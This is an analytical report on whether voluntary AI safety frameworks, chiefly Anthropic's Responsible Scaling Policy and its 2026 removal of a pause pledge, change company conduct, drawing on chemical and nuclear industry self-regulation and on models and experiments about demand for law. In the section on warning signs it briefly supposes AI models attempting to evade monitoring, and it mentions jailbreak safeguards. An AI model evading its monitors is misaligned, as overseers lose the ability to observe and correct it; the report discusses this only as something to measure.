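The study gives good evidence that the text of a framework is unstable and that readers can't rely on a company's summary of the changes. An auditor who checks a company's conduct against only the current version will miss every promise the company has already dropped. But a weaker text doesn't prove weaker conduct, because a company can simplify a document while its staff carry on as before.

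### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability in advance and required safeguards for each. Anthropic was to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic presented this as a public promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

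Williams and Freund point to a clause in the original 2023 text that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

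The policy's clearest test came in May 2025, when Anthropic's models were approaching its threshold for helping people make chemical and biological weapons and the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it. Under the rules it had published by that April, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the threshold or had the next set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It activated ASL-3 as a precaution. Besides the classifiers, ASL-3 includes access controls, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and stronger security against the theft of model weights.

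Building all this took a lot of work, but Anthropic later described the costs to the company as "reasonable". That same month, it also made the standard easier to meet. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a revision of 14 May 2025 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against. Previously, the standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that misuse of its models' weapons-related capabilities was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model. That may well be right, but the company still adjusted a requirement at about the time it took effect.

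In version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge to pause. Its main argument was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while less careful rivals carried on, it argued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. One executive told TIME, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet its higher standards alone, citing a judgement by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

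Another argument was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to stop. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promises regular Risk Reports assessing the danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them, and it now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept the ASL-3 protections already in place.

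Stelling and colleagues praised Anthropic for explaining the change at length, but Zhu found that the explanation covered why the policy had changed much better than what had changed. The rewrite contained 86 material changes, and the explanation did not identify 58 of them on the strict reading, or 27 on the lenient one. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every other revision since version 2.2, but not with this one, which was the largest.

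Reactions differed even among people who worry about catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had said so, but he conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that it had committed itself irrevocably.

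### What happened at the next threshold

Anthropic soon reached a threshold at which the old pledge might have mattered, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts this threshold as met if it sees or expects AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they otherwise would, if automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and if the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

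Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, tracked Anthropic's changing statements about the threshold as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

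The finding did not automatically oblige Anthropic to stop. At this threshold, the company plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, to pursue ambitious security research, to test its models' behaviour systematically, and to publish the results subject to outside review. It also promises to delay development in two situations, but only once it has a model that meets the threshold or, in the first of them, is about to have one:

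- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite, in which rivals are close behind and some are careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's October prospectus in a similar way. He expected Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but to slow down only if the whole industry did.

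Anthropic had already carried out one of its plans, to build an automated system for finding jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the system on 6 October, almost three months early. The system was meant to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, and Anthropic itself judged that it did. As for the other plans, Zinner reported on 12 November that the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

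The old policy might not have forced a pause. Version 2.2 would have required stronger safeguards, but Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined, and it could have used the exception for careless rivals. Without a mandatory pause, Anthropic may have found it easier to announce that it had met the threshold, as its argument about honesty implies. But the announcement may have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

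### Two readings of the same history

A sceptic would say that a safety commitment is supposed to withstand competition, and that one that gives way to it isn't binding. Anthropic kept its promise while the burden was "reasonable". It widened the exception in 2024, narrowed the security standard in 2025 and removed the pledge in 2026, before it reached the levels at which keeping the pledge might have been ruinous. It gave competition as the reason.

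A defender would say that the policy changed Anthropic's conduct while it lasted. The company had a deadline for building protections that no law required. It activated them even though the evidence was ambiguous, and they stayed in place after the pledge ended. Staff who wanted more time or money for safeguards could point to a rule. Anthropic calls this an "internal forcing function".

These readings are compatible, since a promise can justify a moderate expense without being strong enough to justify losing a race to competitors. The sceptic therefore considers the frameworks nearly worthless, because she cares most about the models whose safeguards are very expensive. Someone who thinks classifiers against biological weapons have already prevented some harm can accept the same history and value the frameworks more.

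The case gives both sides reason to distrust the idea of a permanent commitment. It is weaker evidence for the defender's claim that the policy caused the safeguards, because that claim comes mainly from Anthropic. The people who wrote the policy were already worried about biological weapons, and that worry might have led them to build classifiers even without the policy.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy does not show whether the protections would have survived without a written promise. Anthropic removed the pledge and kept the protections, but it also promised in the new policy to maintain them.

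### Why none of this measures the effect of a framework

Stelling and colleagues studied what companies promise, as did Zhu, while Wang and colleagues studied what companies say they have done. None of the three studies measures what companies have actually done or what they would have done without the promises, so none measures the effect of the promises, which is the difference between the two.

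Better access would help establish what companies have done. METR saw private data for its reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, although Anthropic could redact non-public information from what METR published. METR (2026) also prepared two versions of its review of the February report, the second to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Outside review can apparently improve what a company discloses. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would go further and embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. People separately dispute how independent such evaluators can be.

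Even an evaluator with complete information would have to work out what would have happened without the framework. Comparing a company before and after it adopts one doesn't settle this, because its models, customers, rivals and legal duties are changing at the same time. Comparing companies is no easier when they imitate one another. If, as a hypothetical example, Anthropic's policy improved its own safeguards by 10 points and led its rivals to improve theirs by 8, a comparison between them would show an effect of only 2 points, even though the policy had improved safeguards at all the companies. Anthropic claims to have influenced its rivals' frameworks and safeguards in this way.

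Records from before a decision would be more informative. If a company had planned to release a model in March, found in February that its framework required another safeguard, and released the model in May, the records would show the delay and its immediate cause. They would be most convincing if an outsider had seen the March date before anyone knew the test results. Wang and colleagues recommend a less demanding public report about six months after a company makes a commitment. The report would list what the company had done and help clarify whether the commitment had changed its conduct.

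Researchers who study voluntary programmes in other industries often compare members with similar firms that didn't join. AI has few firms to compare. Those without a framework include Mistral, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in home country, business and model capability. Any of these factors could explain a difference in conduct.

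## What voluntary programmes in other industries achieved

The chemical industry has far more firms than AI, and most of them never joined its voluntary programme, Responsible Care. This gives researchers the comparison group that AI largely lacks. They also have a better outcome measure than anyone has for AI safety frameworks, one that doesn't depend on what members choose to publish. Since 1987, larger US plants have had to report their releases of more than two hundred toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, whether or not their owners belong to the programme. The companies write these reports themselves, and some may be more careful than others.

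### Responsible Care

The main trade association of the US chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but the programme set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress every year. It could meet the requirement to reduce waste by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so, and one board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers also write their own thresholds and judge their own compliance.

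King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other firms. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A facility's "relative emissions" are its actual emissions minus this prediction, so a positive score means that it is dirtier than others of its size and type. A firm improves if its average score falls from one year to the next.

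Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was about 0.045 points a year, on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself before and after joining or leaving, though few firms changed status, so this test had little data. They rated the finding that members did worse as "weakly supported", but were more confident that membership had not helped.

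Pollution fell by nearly half across the industry over the decade. The decline sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, the programme could have reduced pollution even though any comparison of members with non-members would show no benefit. Comparisons between AI developers have the same problem when developers copy one another's safeguards.

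The programme may also have protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish deplete the stock they depend on, whereas chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which they could do by changing perceptions instead of emissions. Critics suspect that AI frameworks work in a similar way.

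### Allowing for who joins

Comparing members with non-members can make a programme look worse or better than it is. It may look worse because firms that find pollution hard to cut join to get help or deflect scrutiny, or better because firms that were going to cut pollution anyway join for the publicity.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Suppose Dow Chemical comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar ones whose owners had no such reason to join gives a better estimate of how membership affects pollution.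 Economists call this method instrumental variables. It would fail if Dow used in Louisiana what it had learned in New Jersey, so they had to assume that such transfers were small. For firms with only one plant, they used other predictors of membership, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

Their final estimate, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Plants overall were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel nearly four years of progress. A possible explanation, which King and Lenox had already proposed, is that membership works as a "smoke screen" that makes it harder for outsiders to tell good firms from bad ones, so the bad ones come under less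 pressure.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. A simpler method, which matches members with non-members that have similar recorded characteristics, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year.

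The larger figure looks unreliable. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the work, it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, which is a lenient test. The estimates also contradict each other. They imply that without the programme, members would have had 4.3 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year, but 6.7 accidents related to process safety or the programme's codes, even though the second group is part of the first. The programme may well have reduced accidents, but it is hard to say by how much.

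Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think accidents fell and pollution didn't because preventing accidents costs companies less than cutting pollution. Preventing accidents mostly takes managers' attention and saves money on liability and insurance. Cutting pollution can mean rebuilding a production process, often to remove chemicals that no law restricts. If they are right, AI frameworks should change conduct most where a safeguard costs little or protects the developer itself, for example against the theft of its models, and least where it means giving up revenue. Anthropic's record fits this, since it kept its weapons classifiers and dropped its pledge to pause.

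### What outside certification changed

The association overhauled Responsible Care in 2002 and made certification by independent auditors compulsory from 2005, so defenders of the programme could reply that these studies cover its weakest years. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, though it could have missed a moderate improvement because serious accidents are rare.

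The auditors checked whether a company had a management system, but did not require it to meet any emissions limit. In the optional reviews that came before certification, for example, a reviewer would confirm that a company had a written plan for chemical spills during transport, but would not find out whether the plan worked (Nash 2002, *Industry Codes of Practice*). An auditor who confirmed that an AI developer had a safety committee and a list of thresholds would be making the same kind of check.

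Responsible Care also had less to add to existing law over time. Quality Digest reported that 87 percent of the programme went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25 percent did by 2002.

Chemical distributors, which buy from the manufacturers and resell, adopted stricter rules. Their association required on-site audits by an outside firm and expelled nine companies that refused. Nash attributes the stricter rules to pressure from the manufacturers, which had begun auditing their distributors and could switch to others. She had no evidence on whether the rules reduced harm. Still, a large customer that refused to buy from an AI developer without an outside audit would be applying a sanction that no framework contains.

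### The nuclear industry's inspectors

People who think self-regulation can work usually cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). US utilities founded it in 1979, months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, and a chapter of its report, *Changing Business as Usual*, has the fullest short account of the institute.

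When the commission wrote its report, INPO inspected every nuclear site every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, but never from the utility under inspection. They spent two weeks at the site and watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO then graded the site from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the 26 utility chief executives and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 led to a shutdown.

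Insurance also gives utilities a financial reason to do well. They insure their plants through a company they own together, so each shares the others' losses. The insurer sees INPO's grades and charges less to insure safer plants. A utility that left INPO would have to show that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its insurance.

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also close a plant. In the 1980s, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. When the owner proposed a plan for reopening, a panel that INPO convened condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

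Opinions differ about which of these features matters most. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, told the oil spill commission that the model depended on committed chief executives, a focus on nuclear safety, industry support, accountability and independence, including from the regulator. King and Lenox emphasise the regulator, and add that few companies were involved and that regulation had already reduced competition between them.

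Two other cases support King and Lenox. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market. In offshore drilling, the death rate per hour worked from 2004 to 2009 was more than four times higher in US waters than in European ones. Many of the same companies worked in both regions, which makes the comparison fairer, but the regions differed in more than regulation.

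The evidence that INPO itself made reactors safer is weaker than its reputation suggests. Emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation have fallen since the 1980s, and *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair as saying that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Lessons from Three Mile Island and regulation by the NRC may also explain the improvements. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether a body that the industry pays for can be impartial, and INPO's secrecy makes this hard to check. Researchers have therefore tested INPO's apparent success much less rigorously than the apparent failure of Responsible Care.

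### What AI developers have and lack

| What the nuclear industry has | What AI developers have |
|---|---|
| A regulator that can close a plant | Some legal duties, but no regulator's veto in OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework |
| Regular inspections by staff from other companies | Outside evaluators, usually on terms agreed with the developer |
| A common grade that all chief executives see | Outsiders' scores for published documents |
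| Insurance premiums tied to the grade | No common grade that an insurer could use |
| Shared standards | A separate framework for each company |
| Senior managers who must answer for results | Senior managers who make or review the decisions |
| A shared fate after one company's accident | Possibly the same, but rivals could also gain customers |

Some of the gaps could close without a new law. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and RAND outlines an industry consortium that would certify companies' security. Who controls such a body matters. The oil spill commission wanted a safety institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbyist. One industry representative described the American Petroleum Institute's standards as the "lowest common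 denominator". The American Petroleum Institute set up the new safety centre itself, and the National Academies later recommended making the centre independent.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Putting pressure on the worst performer is easier in an industry with few firms, where the chief executives all know each other. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), an advocacy group, similarly limits its proposed federal rules to a handful of developers because the greatest risks are concentrated there. But utilities can lend each other engineers without losing customers, whereas an AI developer that let a rival's staff inspect its unreleased model might give away its lead. Antitrust law can also restrict how competitors punish one another.

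The effect of a voluntary programme on rare catastrophes is harder to measure. The accident study drew on 304 accidents and still produced inconsistent estimates. Suppose each of twelve AI developers had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, independently of the others. They would cause one roughly every four years on average, but there would still be about a 9 percent chance of ten years passing without any. Many people would take such a decade as proof that the frameworks worked.

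The nuclear industry works around this by counting smaller warning signs, such as unplanned shutdowns. AI developers could count attempts by models to evade monitoring, or safeguards that failed in use. But they would have to choose these measures carefully. BP reported that its rates of injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. In the same period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and investigators found that managers had tracked and rewarded workers' personal safety while neglecting the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. Similarly, a developer's model could refuse more jailbreaks each year while a different danger grows.

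INPO also developed around large reactors of a few familiar designs, which barely change between inspections, whereas an AI developer can release several models in two years. Even INPO is struggling with newer technology. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme, and an adviser to another company said it was "too early" to commit. ARI's 2026 proposal would instead require developers to report to the federal government every quarter on how far they had automated AI research, and within four business days if something important changed.

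## Models and experiments on whether voluntary action weakens demand for law

Responsible Care may have been useful to chemical companies even though it did nothing to cut their pollution. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, cite a report that Union Carbide had used the programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. They also quote an official of the US appliance makers' association as saying, "The alternative to government regulation is judicious self-regulation." Their model explains when voluntary action succeeds in forestalling regulation and, more surprisingly, why the public might gain from it.

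### Offering just enough

In the model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public sees these cuts and decides whether to campaign for a law. A campaign is expensive because people have to find out how the pollution affects them, organise and lobby. If they campaign, the companies lobby against them, and the strictness of the law depends on how hard each side lobbies. The companies then make and sell their products under whatever limits apply.

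To forestall the law, companies have to offer enough that a campaign is no longer worth its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would give the public safeguards worth 10 and that the campaign would cost 4, for a gain of 6. An offer of 6 wouldn't be enough, because the public could accept it and campaign for more. In this example, companies have to offer 8:

| | No offer, public campaigns | Offer of 8, public campaigns anyway | Offer of 8, no campaign |
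|---|---|---|---|
| Value of safeguards | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Cost of campaign | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Gain to the public | **6** | **8** | **8** |

The public gets weaker safeguards than the law would have brought, but it is better off because it avoids the cost of the campaign. The companies also gain because they provide less protection and don't have to lobby.

The general argument is that campaigning after companies have made an offer is better for the public than campaigning without one (8 against 6), because the public ends up with more safeguards in total and spends less on lobbying, since it has less left to win. To prevent a campaign, companies have to make staying at home at least as good for the public as campaigning after the offer. Staying at home must therefore also be better for the public than campaigning with no offer.

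Companies offer nothing if campaigning would cost the public so much that nobody would start. As the cost falls, they offer more to prevent a campaign, until they would rather fight one. Suppose they won't offer more than 11. If a campaign costs 1.75, an offer of 11 is just enough to prevent it. If it costs 1.70, 11 is slightly too little, so they offer nothing, and the public campaigns and gains only 8.3. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that governments can hurt consumers by paying for consumer lobbying. They also want antitrust law to let companies agree on voluntary limits, because each company is otherwise tempted to leave the effort to its rivals.

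They tested one prediction, that companies pollute less when the threat of regulation is greater. US releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although no law required the cuts. Releases per dollar of output were lower in states where more people belonged to two large environmental groups, even after they adjusted for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. This fits the model, but such states may differ in other ways, and the test doesn't show that the cuts forestalled any law. If the prediction holds for AI, campaigning for a law could improve the frameworks even if the law never passes.

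### Why the public might lose

The public gains only if companies can't take back what they have offered. Maxwell and colleagues are thinking of commitments such as a cleaner process built into a factory, or a contract that gives an environmental group control over how a company logs a forest. AI frameworks are much easier to undo, though Anthropic's weapons classifiers are closer to what the model assumes than its abandoned pledge to pause. In the example, the full promise is worth 8 to the public and fighting for the law is worth 6, so the public loses if companies keep less than three quarters of the promise. If they kept only half once campaigners had stopped pushing for the law, the public would get 4.

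The model also assumes that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Otherwise a promise might weaken the public's threat. Suppose a promise helped companies lobby so effectively that a campaign would leave the public with only 5. The companies could then forestall the law by offering 5, and the public would be worse off than with no promise. People who say that frameworks lull legislators in effect reject this assumption.

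In the model, voluntary and legal safeguards also protect against the same harm. But a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks could prevent a law that would also have covered discrimination or surveillance, and the framework would do little for the people who suffer those harms.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the outcome may be far from the best one for society. Each consumer leaves campaigning to others, so the laws they win are too weak, and the voluntary safeguards that replace those laws can be weaker still.

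### When a regulator waits

In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2015) study delay, a cost that Maxwell and colleagues leave out. In their simplest game, a company can restrain itself or a regulator can impose the same restraint at any time, and either step is permanent. Both prefer that the company act, because regulation means paperwork for the company and monitoring for the regulator. But if the regulator expects the company to act soon, it waits, and if the company expects the regulator to wait, it does nothing. In the only stable outcome, each acts at unpredictable moments, just often enough that the other is willing to wait.

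The company acts at a rate of r(s − q)/q a year and the regulator at a rate of rc/k. Here r is the discount rate, s the yearly benefit of restraint, q the regulator's extra yearly cost if it has to impose the restraint, c the company's yearly cost of restraint, and k the company's extra yearly cost under regulation. Suppose r is 5 percent, s is 4, and c and k are both 1:

| | Regulator's extra cost q = 1 | q = 2 |
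|---|---|---|
| Rate at which the company acts, per year | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Rate at which the regulator acts, per year | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average wait | 5 years | 10 years |
| Chance that the regulator acts first | 25% | 50% |

Oddly, the regulator is more likely to end up regulating when regulation costs it more. The company knows that such a regulator is in less of a hurry, so it delays voluntary action, and the regulator more often regulates before the company acts.

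On average, the regulator does no better than if it had regulated on the first day, because the losses from delay cancel out the savings it hoped for. Activists do worse, because they don't mind who brings about the restraint and so only lose by waiting. Their loss is 20 percent of the total benefit in the first column and a third in the second. The company gains because it pays less than it would have under immediate regulation.

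Without a regulator, the result reverses. Activists can threaten only a boycott, and voluntary restraint is the most they can win. In 1995, for example, Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink an old oil storage platform at sea. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40 percent, and the company dropped the plan after two months.

The models' conclusions about voluntary action differ because they compare it with different alternatives. Maxwell and colleagues assume that the public can get a law only by paying for a campaign. Egorov and Harstad assume that the regulator would have acted at once if the company had been unable to regulate itself. So someone who thinks legislators were ready to act on AI has more reason to resent the frameworks than someone who thinks a law would always have needed a long fight. Which view is right may vary by place. The published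 version, Egorov and Harstad (2017), notes that self-regulation and activism are more common in the United States and public regulation is more common in Europe, as the model would predict.

### Telling people about voluntary programmes

Experiments can test whether people want a law less once they hear that companies are already acting voluntarily. In the largest set of experiments, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz asked Americans about proposed environmental laws, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna or a rule that new cars must get at least 60 miles per gallon (*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, 2018).

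Each person gave an opinion of a law, then imagined that companies had voluntarily done something less drastic and gave their opinion of the law again. The researchers varied how many companies took part (all or half) and how much they did. In the tuna case, companies agreed to stop fishing in either 40 or 20 percent of the waters where the fish live. For cars, the modest version was 40 miles per gallon, close to the existing legal requirement. Finally, each person considered the same programme with the other level of participation.

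The table shows how far support for the law moved on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person answered questions about three laws, and the ranges cover the average results for the first, second and third law they saw.

| Group | Number | All companies, ambitious | All companies, modest | Half, ambitious | Half, modest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | 2,374 | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |
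| People who had signed a climate petition | 1,722 | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| Government officials, 2015 | 923 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

Support for the laws also fell among a sample of 1,708 members of the public, and whether the programme was ambitious or modest made little difference.

In 2016 Malhotra and colleagues asked another 608 officials about more levels of participation. Support for a law fell by 12 to 16 points when every company took part, by 7 to 11 when 95 percent did, by 4 or 5 when 75 percent did, and by 1 to 4 when about half did. A few companies that refuse to join can therefore prevent much of the drop in support.

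An early version of the study, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), concluded that voluntary programmes reduce support only when nearly all companies join. The published abstract says only that the effect was strongest when all of them did. This caution is justified, because a programme with half the companies looks worse to someone who has just considered one with all of them. Counting only each person's first answer about a programme, support fell with half participation by 6 to 8 points among the Audubon supporters and 4 points among the 2015 officials. With full participation, it fell by 17 to 19 points among the supporters and 9 points among the officials.

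People seem to respond more to how many companies join than to how much the industry does in total. If half the tuna companies stay out of 40 percent of the waters, the average restraint is the same as if all of them stay out of 20 percent. For wind turbines and plastic packaging, the ambitious programmes with half the companies would achieve more than the modest programmes with all of them. Yet across all the issues, modest programmes with every company reduced support for a law much more than ambitious programmes with half of them. This doesn't fit Maxwell and colleagues' model well, since the public in that model cares about the total amount of pollution. The response may still be reasonable, because only a law can reach the companies that refuse to join. But an industry might therefore weaken demand for a law by getting every company to sign something modest.

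People answering the questions also had to suppose that companies had really taken the voluntary steps. Someone who doubts that AI companies will keep their promises might react less.

In a different field, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer found that voluntary initiatives can reduce public pressure to regulate what companies do abroad (*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, 2020).

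### When a company's example raises support

In two studies, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, tested whether voluntary action by companies makes people less interested in a law, because the problem seems under control, or more interested, because the action draws attention to it. They found that announced changes in corporate practice could increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. An average could therefore hide a rise in support in one group and a fall in another.

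The two sets of results are compatible, mainly because the studies asked about different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make everyone do what some companies had already chosen to do. If a big restaurant chain stops buying eggs from caged hens, a law against cages looks more practical, and the chain has less reason to oppose it. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further than the voluntary programme. A complete ban on tuna looks less necessary if every tuna company agrees to protect a fifth of the fishing grounds.

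If the same is true of AI, voluntary frameworks would increase support for a law that requires companies to publish and follow a framework, and reduce support for stricter laws, such as a licence requirement for training large models or a ban on training them. A developer's claim that frameworks prepared the way for legislation and a critic's claim that they forestalled the legislation she wanted could then both be true.

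The number of companies that act voluntarily probably matters too. One well-known company can show that a practice is affordable while leaving an obvious need for a law to cover the others. When the whole industry adopts the practice, a law seems less necessary.

### AI commitments are still untested

No published experiment appears to have tested how AI companies' voluntary safety commitments affect support for AI laws. In one of the closest studies, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation. Good news about AI can therefore weaken demand for rules, but a company's promise to restrain itself might work differently from a message about the environment.

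*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to judge packages of AI rules whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. People who trusted technology companies more were not significantly less supportive of regulation, which is a small reason to doubt that a reassuring framework would change many people's views on regulation. But this finding compares people with different levels of trust, so it can't show what would happen if a framework made the same people more trusting.

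Polls can't measure the effect either. In May 2026, Balara (2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 77 percent of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Demand for law was still strong more than two and a half years after the first framework appeared, but it might have been even stronger without the frameworks.

Researchers could cheaply and properly test whether voluntary frameworks weaken support for law. They could tell one group nothing about frameworks, tell a second that twelve developers have one, and tell a third that a developer later weakened its own. They could then ask everyone about two laws, one that makes the existing promises compulsory and one that is much stricter. The environmental evidence suggests that any fall in support should be limited because some developers, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, have no framework.

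### From opinions to laws

Opinions measured in an experiment can differ a good deal from political pressure. Participants heard about a voluntary programme seconds before they answered, whereas most voters have probably never heard of an AI safety framework. Participants heard no reply from campaigners, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. Answering a survey question also takes little effort, while the model by Maxwell and colleagues is about whether people will spend the time and money needed to campaign. Someone whose stated support for a law fell by 15 points could still sign a petition for it.

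The officials' answers are a better guide to lawmaking than the public's, but only about 9 percent of the officials contacted in 2015 and 6 percent in 2016 completed the survey. Roughly three quarters of the respondents in 2015, and 80 percent in 2016, worked in local government, which doesn't decide on a national tuna ban. Malhotra and colleagues found no large differences between levels of government in 2015, though that sample included only about 100 federal officials.

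Whether a shift in opinion matters also depends on how popular the law was beforehand. Among the officials surveyed in 2016, a programme with full participation reduced support for a law by 11 percentage points. A proposal with 55 percent support would lose its majority after a drop of that size. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 percent of likely voters favoured a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and that proposal would keep its majority after the same drop.

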